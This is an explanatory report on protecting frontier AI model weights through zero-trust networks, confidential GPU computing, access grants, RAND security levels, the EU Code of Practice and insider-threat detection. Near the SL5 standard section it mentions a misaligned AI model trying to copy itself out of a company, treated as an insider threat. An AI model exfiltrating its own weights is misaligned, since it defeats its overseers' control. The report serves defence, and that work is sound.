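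Inside the zones, the draft accepts a good deal of trust based on location. Guo and colleagues write that encrypting traffic within the cluster "may not be practical at this time", though it may become so as hardware improves. They suggest using private networks with no route to the outside instead. They also class the connections between a job's machines as authorised internal ones. This reasoning directly contradicts Tenet 2, since SP 800-207 tells designers not to treat a private network as a zone of implicit trust.

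The draft also allows machines in the cluster to accept connections from one another under the same identity without asking for a second factor again after the first login. Under the draft, users who have entered the cluster should need no additional authorization to use its storage. This provision probably refers to logins and not to permission for individual files, because ordinary file permissions still apply. Even so, it fits poorly with tenet 3, under which authorization for one resource doesn't automatically give access to another.

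The draft's approach to logs may matter more to an AI developer. Because large clusters produce enormous logs, the draft gives first priority for logging to the management zone, then the access zone, and a lower priority to storage and computing. This order makes sense in a scientific laboratory, where an intruder in the management zone could disrupt everyone's work. But an AI developer's model weights are in storage and on the GPUs, so the company would have the least detailed logs for the zones it most wants to protect.

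The draft also allows operators to inspect a copy of a large data flow if inspecting the original would slow it down. The inspection system can then raise an alarm about a suspicious transfer but can't stop it, because the original data has already passed through. Blocking the transfer would require a separate limit on outbound data.

Rose and colleagues at NIST expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeters, and they ask designers to shrink implicit trust zones while keeping delays small. By that standard, the four zones improve on a single boundary around everything. But a permanent computing zone in which all jobs share one fabric is still a perimeter with weak defences inside it.

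Zones that last only as long as a job come much closer to zero trust. SP 800-223 describes clusters in which software controls the network and can isolate each multi-machine job in its own zone. The company would create the zone after checking the researcher, the code and the requested data, and remove it when the job ended. Being in the zone would then depend on an access decision about that job. The 12,500 machines would still trust each other, but only while running that job.

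### Confidential computing on GPUs

Even when jobs are isolated, the developer has to trust whoever controls the machines, because a processor has to work on unencrypted data and an administrator can normally read a machine's memory. Confidential computing addresses this by having the processor set up a protected environment that the rest of the machine can't read. The processor can also produce signed evidence of what is running there, which is called attestation.

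Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined NVIDIA's version, which the company introduced with its Hopper generation of GPUs. It works together with similar protection in AMD or Intel processors, in roughly this way:

1. The main processor runs the job in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that virtual machine's memory with its own temporary key.
2. The GPU starts up, and a security processor inside it accepts only control software with a valid NVIDIA signature.
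3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for the data that passes between them.
4. The GPU produces a report on its own state. It signs the report with a key that traces back to an identity burned into the chip during manufacture, so that others can check that the GPU is genuine and properly configured.
5. The weights travel to the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts them and keeps them unencrypted in its own memory while it works.

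The design assumes that an attacker may control the machine's operating system, the software that manages its virtual machines, and the link between processor and GPU. The attacker may also change the GPU's firmware or remove the card. Protecting the link is worthwhile because earlier researchers had shown that someone who spies on it and on the processor's memory could reconstruct an AI model. The design doesn't try to stop an attacker from shutting the machine down, or from opening the chip package to probe the memory inside.

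A developer could encrypt a saved model and use attestation to control access to it, releasing the key only to a machine whose report matched the approved hardware and software. The machine's administrators and the cloud company that owned it would then be unable to read the weights in the ordinary way. This would be a much stronger check than a network address and would fit tenet 5, under which no machine is inherently trusted.

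Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from the job that uses them. Any code running in the confidential virtual machine can access the unencrypted data, so a poisoned library could access the weights. Gu and colleagues stress that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, which depends on AMD and Intel technology. They cite a series of recent flaws in that technology.

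They also found the NVIDIA system hard to examine because much of the software is closed and the public documents leave out many technical details. The researchers modified the open parts of NVIDIA's drivers to record messages to the GPU, substituted altered libraries for some of the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They still couldn't determine which of two processors inside the GPU performs some security tasks, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the patents named the other. This makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary, but it shows how much an outside reviewer has to guess. They were more concerned about the system's complexity. To stay compatible with older software, NVIDIA protected several data routes between processor and GPU separately, which gives attackers more places to look for a mistake. The team reported its security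 findings to NVIDIA.

A developer that adopts this technology trusts its own administrators less and NVIDIA's engineers more. That may well be a good exchange, because NVIDIA's engineers have no access to the developer's cluster, but the developer can't fully check their work.

### What confidential computing costs

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much confidential mode slows a single NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The GPU served three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters but held only one at a time, so it often had to unload one and load another. The team ran each 20-minute test with confidential mode on and off. Across tests, they varied the pattern of requests, the time limit for answers and the rules for grouping requests.

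| Measure | Result with confidential mode off, compared with on |
|---|---|
| Delay before an answer | 20–30% lower |
| Requests completed per unit of time | 45–70% higher |
| Share of time the GPU spent on answering | About 50% higher |
| Answers within 40 seconds | 70%, against 50% |
| Answers within 60 seconds | 85%, against 70% |
| Answers within 80 seconds | Above 90% in both modes |

Switching on confidential mode reduced the number of requests completed by about 31 to 41%. Nearly all the extra time went into loading models, because the system had to encrypt and decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes. A service that keeps one model loaded all day would therefore lose much less, while a researcher who compares twenty checkpoints in an afternoon would be closer to the conditions of the experiment.

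The overhead for training is hard to estimate from this. A training job loads its model once, so the loading delay would hardly matter over a week. But the job also moves data continually, and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues cite earlier work that identified encrypted transfers as the main bottleneck for confidential AI on the H100. They also cite a 2022 study which found that the protected environments of the time could not easily provide both security and speed on demanding cluster workloads.

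Confidential computing also conflicts with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which speeds up large training jobs by avoiding extra copies of data. Confidential virtual machines normally treat the network card as untrusted and block it from their private memory, so they have to encrypt data and copy it to a separate buffer that the card can read. A newer feature called trusted I/O is meant to let approved devices access private memory directly, which might remove the extra copy.

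Gu and colleagues could discuss trusted I/O and support for multiple GPUs only in principle. Their test machine had eight H100s but didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they assigned one to each virtual machine. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also used one GPU, so neither team measured the communication between GPUs that occurs in every step of a large training run.

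## Trust based on role, and who may read model weights

Confidential computing can stop a machine's administrators from reading the weights, but the developer still has to decide which people and programs may use the decryption key. Many organisations grant this kind of access by job. For example, a new member of the pretraining team, which handles the first phase of a model's training, gets the team's access on the first day and keeps it until they leave. SP 800-207 discourages this practice, though less firmly than it discourages trust based on a network address.

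### What NIST says about roles

Rose and colleagues describe a role as a collection of privileges that several subjects hold. They write that each subject should receive privileges individually and "not simply because they may fit into a particular role". The word "simply" implies that a researcher's position can count in favour of a request but is not a sufficient reason to approve it.

The requester's role is still one of the facts the policy engine gets from the company's identity system. Access rules should start from what NIST calls the organisation's "defined mission roles and needs". In a 2022 draft of their guide, Borchert and colleagues likewise have each check cover the requester's identity and role, the health of the device and the sensitivity of the resource.

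NIST's advice on individual privileges appears in its description of the policy engine's inputs, and none of the seven tenets mentions roles. A company could therefore say it follows all seven and still grant access by job title. This would be hard to defend under Tenet 3, because two people with the same title rarely need the same files for their current tasks.

Roles persist because they save work. A company with 500 researchers and 2,000 saved models has a million combinations of person and model, and nobody could decide each one by hand. With 20 roles and 50 groups of models, there are only 1,000 decisions to make. But nearly everyone gets some access they don't need, and an intruder with stolen credentials gets it too. Rose and colleagues warn that a policy engine that judges each request in isolation can miss an attack that stays within the subject's allowed role. For example, if the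 pretraining role covers 300 saved models, an intruder with that role can copy all 300 without breaking a rule.

Besides micro-segmentation, NIST describes an approach called enhanced identity governance, which makes a person's privileges the main requirement for access. The person's device or location can also affect how much access they get, for instance by limiting them to part of a dataset. This approach suits outside cloud services where the company can't install its own gateways. NIST notes that such systems often give every device a basic network connection, which an intruder can use to look for targets.

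### One request and four kinds of grant

Suppose a pretraining researcher notices that a new model makes odd mistakes about dates. Another team has trained the model further since pretraining, and the researcher wants to find out which phase introduced the fault. To do this, the researcher needs one of the other team's checkpoints for about three days.

Role-based access control ties permissions to a job. If a pretraining researcher needs one of another team's checkpoints for three days, the system refuses the request because the pretraining role covers only pretraining checkpoints. An administrator could add the other team's checkpoints to the pretraining role, but then every pretraining researcher could read them. The administrator could instead give this one researcher the other team's role, but that would give access to all of that team's checkpoints and probably let the researcher change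 them. Both solutions grant far more access than the researcher needs, and someone has to remember to undo them. A researcher who changes projects every few months can accumulate unneeded roles for years.

With attribute-based access control, the policy engine checks facts about the person, program, device and resource against a rule. The rule might let the researcher read the checkpoint if they belong to a project investigating this model, their laptop has current software, and the checkpoint doesn't carry the highest sensitivity label. The researcher's role can be one of these facts. Of the four kinds of grant, the attribute-based one is closest to tenet 4, which calls for dynamic policy.

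Rose and colleagues describe two ways to decide on access from the facts about a request. A criteria-based engine grants access only if the request meets every condition. A score-based engine gives each fact a weighted score, adds the scores and compares the total with a threshold for that resource. If the total is too low, the engine can refuse the request or grant less access, such as permission to read but not to write. Scores adapt faster to changing circumstances, but a request from a healthy laptop during normal working hours could pass despite a weak reason to see the model weights. Fixed conditions therefore seem safer for an unreleased frontier model. Both methods depend on accurate labels. If nobody has recorded which project produced a checkpoint, the engine can't test whether the researcher belongs to that project.

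If a researcher's access to a checkpoint expires after three days and they don't request it again, a thief who steals their credentials a month later can't use them to open the checkpoint. The time limit doesn't help decide whether the researcher should have had access in the first place, and it does little to prevent copying, which can take minutes.

Under multi-party approval, a grant takes effect only after other people agree. A member of the team that made the checkpoint can judge whether the investigation makes sense, and might suggest a smaller test model instead. An intruder using the researcher's account would have to deceive or compromise a second person. But the approvers see only the request, not what the researcher later does with the file. An approver who gets forty requests a day may stop reading them, and an approver from the researcher's own team has a reason to say yes.

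A company can combine all four controls. The researcher's role could determine whether they may request access to the weights, and the policy engine could reject requests from unsafe laptops. Colleagues would then judge the reason for the request, and access would expire when the investigation was due to end.

### OpenAI's arrangement in 2024

In June 2024, OpenAI described a system for its research supercomputers that had elements of all four. Its central part, an internal service called AccessManager, sent each request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Policies could be strict or flexible, and access to storage that contained model weights required approval from more than one party. Grants for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless someone renewed them. OpenAI said these controls reduced the risk from insiders and from hijacked employee accounts.

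The pretraining researcher in the example would have searched AccessManager for the storage they needed, and GPT-4 would have suggested a role that gave access to it. OpenAI wanted to steer staff towards specific roles because they otherwise relied on broad ones with too many permissions. In case the model suggested the wrong role, the requester checked its suggestion, and so did an approver if the policy required approval.

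OpenAI used roles as packages of permissions that individuals requested for a limited time. This fits NIST's advice quite well, since a researcher's position alone did not give access to the storage that held the weights.

Kubernetes role policies also limited what research programs could do on the cluster. An admission controller enforced basic security settings on each workload, including limits on its privileges and network access. OpenAI ran some riskier tasks in gVisor, which isolates a program more strongly from the machine it runs on. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, assessed login risk at the start of a session. Outbound controls blocked connections to internet addresses not on an approved list.

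OpenAI also required multi-party approval before changes to the infrastructure code reached its deployment branch. Otherwise, an engineer acting alone might have been able to change the infrastructure and remove the approval requirement for access to weights.

OpenAI did not publish how many approvers a grant required, how long it lasted or how many people held one. Its description would fit a one-day grant approved by the security team and the model's owner, or a much weaker one-year grant approved by two teammates. The approvals covered storage accounts, each of which could hold many models, so a researcher who needed one checkpoint might have received access to several.

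### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SLs) by the most capable attackers that each should probably stop, and lists the minimum measures for each. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. It presents the lists as benchmarks for security teams, not as a standard companies must meet.

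Zero trust appears in the lists for SL1 to SL4. RAND ties each level to a stage of the Zero Trust Maturity Model from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. SL1 corresponds to Traditional, the model's starting point, so it requires almost no progress toward zero trust.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | CISA stage | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Traditional | Relevant groups of employees |
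| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Initial | Relevant employees, including the whole development team |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Advanced | Limited numbers of people, through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Leading state-level groups in their standard operations | Optimal | As SL3, with specialised hardware for every outside interface |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Optimal, carried over from SL4 | As SL4, with stored weights on a completely isolated network |

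RAND lists zero trust among its measures for the company's network and other sensitive assets, and lists measures for the weights separately. It therefore treats zero trust as a foundation for security across the whole company. Several of the experts considered it critical, but RAND does not rely on it alone to keep the weights from being copied.

At the lower levels, access depends heavily on role. RAND's version of least privilege at SL1 uses a few predefined roles, such as engineering and human resources, which is close to the practice NIST discourages. SL2 has better safeguards, including physical security keys and a ban on keeping weights on laptops. But the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

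SL3 removes direct read access to the weights, even for authorised users, because anyone who can read the files can easily copy them. RAND suggests three alternatives:

- Researchers use functions that the security team has reviewed. One function might run an input through the model and return the result from its last layer.
- Researchers run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave it.
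- Researchers work freely with the weights on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where security staff stop electronic devices from entering or leaving.

The reviewed functions need careful design. If a function returns one weight at a time, a user can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. RAND also warns that if a system lets users choose their own loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors) and see the resulting score, an engineer could use it to extract the weights.

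Reviewed functions would let the pretraining researcher ask the other team's model hundreds of questions about dates without receiving any weights. A study of how particular weights cause the mistakes would probably need the server or the isolated room. RAND acknowledges that many existing research methods don't fit any of the three alternatives. For example, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, needs full access to the weights.

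Under RAND's SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the server with limited output, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may copy the weights. Nobody keeps access permanently, and outside services get no access. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

The more people who can read the weights, the more likely it is that at least one will turn dishonest or lose control of their account. If each person has a 0.1% chance of this per year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one case in a year is 63% with 1,000 people, about 10% with 100, and 2% with 20. These figures are only illustrative, and the real benefit of restricting access could be smaller because a determined attacker would concentrate on whoever still had it.

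Some of the experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the company aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. This seems right for the many researchers who need a model's outputs and not its weights. If 900 of the 1,000 people in the calculation have access only through a well-designed text interface, they add little to the risk of theft, and the company can concentrate on the other 100. Researchers whose work requires the weights themselves remain the difficult cases.

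### Why ideas are harder to restrict

A researcher who gets access to another team's weights may also learn how that team trained its model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, notes that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. It applies RAND's approach to such "algorithmic insights," its term for new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

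These insights are valuable because they reduce the cost of training. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A competitor who stole the insights could save years of work.

A company can keep a saved model in a few places, put a gateway in front of each and record everyone who passes through. A research insight is harder to control because it may be in code on many laptops, in documents and messages, and in the memory of everyone who attended a meeting. Colleagues can also explain it to each other over lunch, where there is no enforcement point. Time limits don't work either, because a researcher whose access to a checkpoint ends after three days still knows the method.

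Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which attackers could obtain insights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, lists 38 for weights. The kinds of attack matter more than the difference in number. Participants in the Brass-Gershovich study rated spying through human contacts, and attacks on weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. An employee may give away an insight in a conference talk or at a party, without anyone breaking into a computer.

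The report defines five insight security levels (ISLs), based on the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The first two consist mostly of good practice that many companies may already follow. ISL3 adds formal labels for sensitive information, a programme against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might work in isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, undergo vetting to government standards and accept limits on travel and communication. Companies may need government help with some of these measures.

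The main principle is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know a complete method and how many machines store it. It becomes stricter at each level from ISL2 upwards. As in NIST's advice on roles, being on the research staff is not enough to justify access. Compartmentalisation is probably more disruptive than restricting weights, because researchers can use a model through an interface without seeing its weights but can't build on an idea without knowing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect security and productivity to conflict more over insights than over weights at the top two levels.

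They don't recommend a particular level. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target. The insight levels add to the protection of weights, so a company that wanted to secure its methods would still need to secure its models.

### The EU Code and the SL5 standard

The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help providers meet them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. The independent experts who chaired its drafting expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

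The Code names zero trust, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists "zero trust architecture" among its security measures, along with multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and a separate guest network. The list closely resembles the access measures in RAND's first three levels and even includes the same network login standard, 802.1x, so the drafters may well have used RAND's report. But RAND specifies a stage of CISA's model for each level, while ASIS International's entry gives no stage, so a company with a modest zero-trust project and one with a mature system could both claim to meet it.

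The Code is more specific about unreleased models. Providers must keep a secure internal register of every device and location that holds their weights. This is necessary because a company can't control access to a copy it has forgotten. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example safety framework that a company might adopt, based mainly on the Code. It includes encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored internal access and measures against insider threats.

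Companies don't have to follow the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them.

A separate project is developing standards for RAND's highest security level, SL5. The group plans to produce a draft technical standard and working prototypes, among other things (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of the standard as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Thiergart had warned in her 2025 talk that frontier companies were not on track even to have the option of SL5.

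The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls and is meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Like NIST's SP 800-234 for computing clusters, it is an overlay on SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls. This first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staffing because companies have to plan these years ahead, so it is not organised around zero trust. That order makes sense, since a company can change its access rules much faster than it can build a data centre. RAND's version of SL5 does include zero trust, because it requires every measure from the lower levels.

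The standard's *Threat Model* covers AI research and software as well as the models, so it includes many of the insights that concern Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. It also classifies a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. A rule that limits access to 20 people would not address this threat if it did not cover the programs running under those people's accounts.

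### What developers report and what outsiders have checked

RAND's benchmarks, the EU Code and the SL5 standard describe what companies should do, but companies' own accounts of what they do are much shorter. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported that the company was working with partners to adopt zero-trust architectures for projects such as Stargate, its programme of new data centres. It did not specify who would be able to read weights there.

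OpenAI reduced standing privileges after the Hugging Face break-in, although it had described expiring access grants for sensitive resources two years earlier. Some standing privileges had evidently remained or built up again. They may have covered systems less sensitive than the storage for weights, but an intruder can use such systems to get closer to that storage.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it described two-party authorisation for access to model weights as one of more than 100 security controls. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. These recommendations are targets and don't show who had access at the time. None of these documents from the three companies includes the number of people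 who can read the weights, so outsiders can't compare them with RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' stated practices with the third draft of the Code. Such a comparison can show which measures companies say they have adopted, but not whether an approver reads the access requests or whether grants actually expire.

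Outside specialists have tested some of OpenAI's defences. The company said in 2024 that a leading security consultancy, which it did not name, had carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) of its research environment. In 2025 it said that the security company SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. These tests are better evidence than a written policy, but neither account includes the results.

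A penetration test can also miss unnecessary access. The testers might fail to reach the weights even though 300 employees had permission to read them and only 30 needed it. To find the other 270, an auditor would need a list of everyone with access, the reasons they gave, the names of their approvers and a record of what they opened. RAND recommends a broader test at SL3, in which an elite outside team receives employee credentials, the system's design and its code, and then tries to act as an insider. This would show what one dishonest researcher could do with ordinary access, but not how many researchers had more access than they needed.

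Companies that sign the EU Code have to report their security measures to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request further information, which could include how many people have access to a model's weights and how long their access lasts.

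## Continuous verification: what is rechecked, when, and with what error rate

Access can become unsafe before it expires. A researcher's laptop may pick up malware, or the project may end early. Tenet 6 of SP 800-207 therefore calls for checks throughout a session. This is usually called continuous verification, but the term covers at least four different checks, and a company can do one well and leave out the rest.

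### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a credential | A thief whose stolen copy has expired, or a person who has walked away, if renewal requires a new login | An intruder on the machine that receives the new credential |
| Rechecking a device | Missing updates, changed settings and known malware | New malware, and a dishonest owner with a healthy laptop |
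| Re-evaluating a grant | A resignation, a transfer or the end of a project, once someone has recorded it | Misuse of access that the person still has good reason to hold |
| Watching behaviour | Activity that is unusual for that person or program | Theft that resembles ordinary work |

A system can issue a new credential without a person logging in. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), uses repeated logins to confirm that the person is still there. One timer limits the whole session, another limits inactivity, and the session must end when either runs out. An access token, which lets a program act for a person, can stay valid long after that person has left, so NIST forbids services to treat a token alone as a sign of presence.

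The company's login service also keeps its own session, separate from the notebook server's. When the notebook session expires, the login service may issue a new credential without asking the researcher for a password or security key. The logs would then show a new credential even though nobody had done anything to obtain it. But requiring constant logins wouldn't solve the problem, because people find ways around them.

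### A 30-day job on 8-hour credentials

A 30-day training run whose credential expires every 8 hours needs 90 credentials, one at the start and 89 renewals. A researcher who works 8 hours a day on 22 of those days could be present for about 22 renewals, which leaves about 67 for nights and weekends. If one of those fails, the job may be unable to save its next checkpoint.

Engineers could avoid this by giving the job a credential that lasts all 30 days, or by leaving the researcher's own credential on the cluster. A thief who copied the 30-day credential on the first day could use it for a month. The researcher's own credential probably gives access to much more than the job needs.

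A workload identity belongs to the program, so its renewal doesn't need a person. One common way to issue such identities is SPIFFE, a specification, together with SPIRE, the software that implements it. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, describes a process that would work roughly like this for a training job:

1. An administrator registers the job with a central server and lists the conditions it must meet. It might have to run on a machine in the training cluster and start from a particular software image.
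2. A SPIRE program on each machine proves the machine's identity to the server, for instance with a document from the cloud provider.
3. When the job requests a credential, the SPIRE program gets information about it from the operating system and Kubernetes, and compares this with the registered conditions.
4. If everything matches, the SPIRE program creates a secret key on the machine and the server signs a certificate for it. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE supplies a new key and certificate before the old ones expire.

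A 30-day job with one-hour certificates would use 720 of them, all renewed automatically. A thief who copied one key could use it for at most an hour, but that is long enough to copy terabytes of weights.

SPIRE keeps checking the machine and the program, but not the researcher. Its certificates show that the registered job is still running on an approved machine. They don't show that the researcher still works for the company, that the project is still approved, or that the result is still needed. Vega puts authorization outside SPIRE's scope, so another system has to decide what the job may read. The condition about the software image covers only how the job started. If the image contained a poisoned library, or the job downloaded one later, the malware would get each new certificate along with the job. Short certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key elsewhere, but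 they don't stop an intruder inside the job.

The company can fill part of this gap by re-evaluating the grant. It could name a person responsible for each job and have the policy engine check daily that this person is still on the project. If that person resigns on day 12, the company could transfer the job to a colleague and withdraw the departing researcher's access to the job's checkpoints, since stopping the run could waste a lot of computing time.

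SPIRE's server also becomes a target. An attacker who gets into its database can register their own programs or add their own keys, which other services may then accept as genuine.

### Trust algorithms

Checks on credentials, devices and grants compare the current state with a record, so they mainly go wrong when the record is out of date. Behaviour is harder to check because the policy engine has to estimate what a person would normally do.

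A policy engine makes its decisions using what NIST calls a trust algorithm. Rose and colleagues distinguish singular algorithms, which evaluate each request on its own, from contextual ones, which also use the recent activity of the person or program making the request. Either kind can use fixed criteria or a weighted score.

In one example, a clerk in a personnel department who typically opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100. A singular algorithm judges each request separately, so it would approve them all because the clerk has permission and the laptop is healthy. A contextual algorithm counts the requests, so it can alert the security team, ask the clerk to log in again or refuse further records.

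Contextual algorithms are slower and require the gateways to report everyone's activity to the policy engine. Rose and colleagues still consider them the ideal. They expect an initial tuning phase in which the engine denies some legitimate requests and administrators adjust the criteria or weights.

They also write that a contextual algorithm can help against an attacker who stays close to a normal set of requests. This seems optimistic, because a thief who used the clerk's account to take 29 records a day would have 580 after 20 working days without leaving the usual range. Elsewhere in the document, they accept that a malicious insider may still be able to open whatever the account is allowed to open. Counting requests helps even less at an AI developer, where a thief may need only one saved model.

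### What is normal for a researcher

A researcher's work varies more from week to week than a clerk's, which makes it hard to set a fixed alert threshold. A researcher might open 2 checkpoints on Monday, none on Tuesday, 45 on Wednesday after a run fails, and 3 on Thursday. An alert set at 30 checkpoints a day would flag Wednesday's legitimate work, while one set at 50 would let a thief take 49 a day without triggering it.

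One alternative is to compare people with their colleagues instead of their own past. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector of the same name that Google has used against insider threats since 2018. For each access, the detector describes the resource by the people who have opened it before, and the employee by the colleagues they meet, review code with or share a manager with. Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers, and the further apart the two lists are, the more suspicious the access.

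Facade needs no examples of real attacks. It learns from a year of ordinary activity, which its designers assume is nearly all harmless, and creates suspicious examples by pairing one employee's profile with a file that somebody else opened. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an ideal model trained this way ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action and context) / (P(action) × P(context))

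Lift is the rate of an action in a given context divided by its overall rate. Here the action is opening a particular resource, and the context is the employee's profile. If 1% of all accesses involve a certain group of checkpoints, but 20% of accesses by people with this researcher's profile do, the lift is 20 and the access looks normal. If only 0.01% of accesses by people with that profile do, the lift is 0.01 and the access looks suspicious. A file therefore doesn't cause an alarm just because it is rarely used.

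This approach handles changing work fairly well. Google updates the profiles daily. At the lowest false-alarm rates, a model whose training data ended a year before the test did about as well as newer ones, despite the company's many reorganisations.

New checkpoints are more of a problem. Facade ignores the first access to any resource because there is no history to compare it with, and a long training run keeps producing new files. The pretraining researcher who borrows another team's model to trace its mistakes about dates might also look suspicious, because she has no history with that team. A developer might reduce such alarms by giving the detector a record of the access grants that colleagues had approved.

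*ADR* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents' sessions at a company. Analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false, largely because of sessions with a lot of context, such as the analysis of large codebases. Researchers routinely do this kind of work. Their tools also change often, and *Chimera* (2025) points out that frequent system updates significantly alter what the logs contain. A detector could mistake the effects of new software for a change in behaviour.

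### Why false alarms outnumber true ones

A developer's systems might handle a million access requests a day, with only ten malicious requests a year. A detector that flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags one innocent request in 10,000 would produce 36,500 false alarms a year, or 100 a day, and nine true alarms a year.

Only about one alarm in 4,000 is real, even though the detector correctly clears 99.99% of innocent requests. Reading that 99.99% as the chance that an alarm is real is the base-rate fallacy. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alarm, 100 alarms a day would take 25 hours, enough to keep three analysts busy every day of the week. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that analysts who get too many alerts soon start to ignore them.

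Assuming that nine out of ten are caught is also optimistic. In a test with simulated attacks at Google, when analysts could check one event in 10,000, Facade found just under 10% of the events in one attack scenario. At that rate, ten malicious requests a year would produce about one true alarm. But an attacker usually makes many requests, and a single true alarm can start an investigation that uncovers the others.

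The simplest way to improve the ratio is to watch fewer requests more closely. Requiring a second sign of trouble helps as well.

| What the detector does | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all one million requests a day | 36,500 | 9 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Checks only the 10,000 a day that concern model weights | 365 | 9 | 1 in 42 |
| Also requires a second sign, present in 10% of false alarms and 80% of true ones | 37 | 7 | 1 in 6 |

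The last two rows assume that all ten malicious requests concern weights. The 10% figure may be too low, because warning signs can occur together in honest work. For example, a researcher close to a deadline may both work late and download a lot.

Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, measured the effect of requiring several kinds of evidence. On logs from 252 simulated employees, false alarms fell from 79.72 to 6.32 a day, but the share of insiders detected also fell, from 100% to 81%. In a separate simulation, confirming an attack took about 2.6 times as long. An attacker could finish copying the weights by then. Kausar and colleagues recommend immediate blocking or an extra login for high-risk actions.

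Facade also ignores an unusual access if several people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time, since they probably had the same business reason. This cut false alarms more than twentyfold for requests to internal websites and services, and almost halved them for database tables. It made no noticeable difference for documents.

Detectors for known techniques can be far more selective. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a company that reduces up to 250 billion log events a day to a handful of tickets for human investigators. Its detector for reverse shells (connections through which an intruder can control a machine from outside) produces an average of 0.48 tickets a day. Reverse shells have recognisable features that may be absent when a dishonest researcher only opens files.

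A company that relies on fixed detection rules can start by revising the noisiest ones. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of one security team's rules for network traffic, found that a minority of the rules caused much of the unnecessary work. Adding exceptions to a rule is a riskier way to reduce its alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist, and any of them might hide a real attack.

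An alarm can trigger another login instead of going to an analyst. SP 800-207 allows this for unusual behaviour, and 100 extra security-key taps a day would hardly bother a staff of a thousand. The extra login can stop a thief who has only a stolen credential, but not a dishonest employee, who has the key.

### How well detectors find insiders

Most published tests use simulated data from CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports that release r4.2 of the data covers 1,000 simulated employees, 70 of them malicious, and 32.8 million activities, 7,316 of them abnormal. That 7% share of malicious employees is higher than any AI developer would expect among its own staff.

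This matters for the 81% that Kausar and colleagues reported. The CERT dataset they used is synthetic, although they call it real enterprise data, and their figures are consistent with a sample of 252 employees that includes all 70 of its insiders. If so, the system found 57 insiders but also flagged 42 of the 182 innocent employees, or 23%, over 501 days. At that rate, a developer with 2,000 honest employees would flag about 460 of them.

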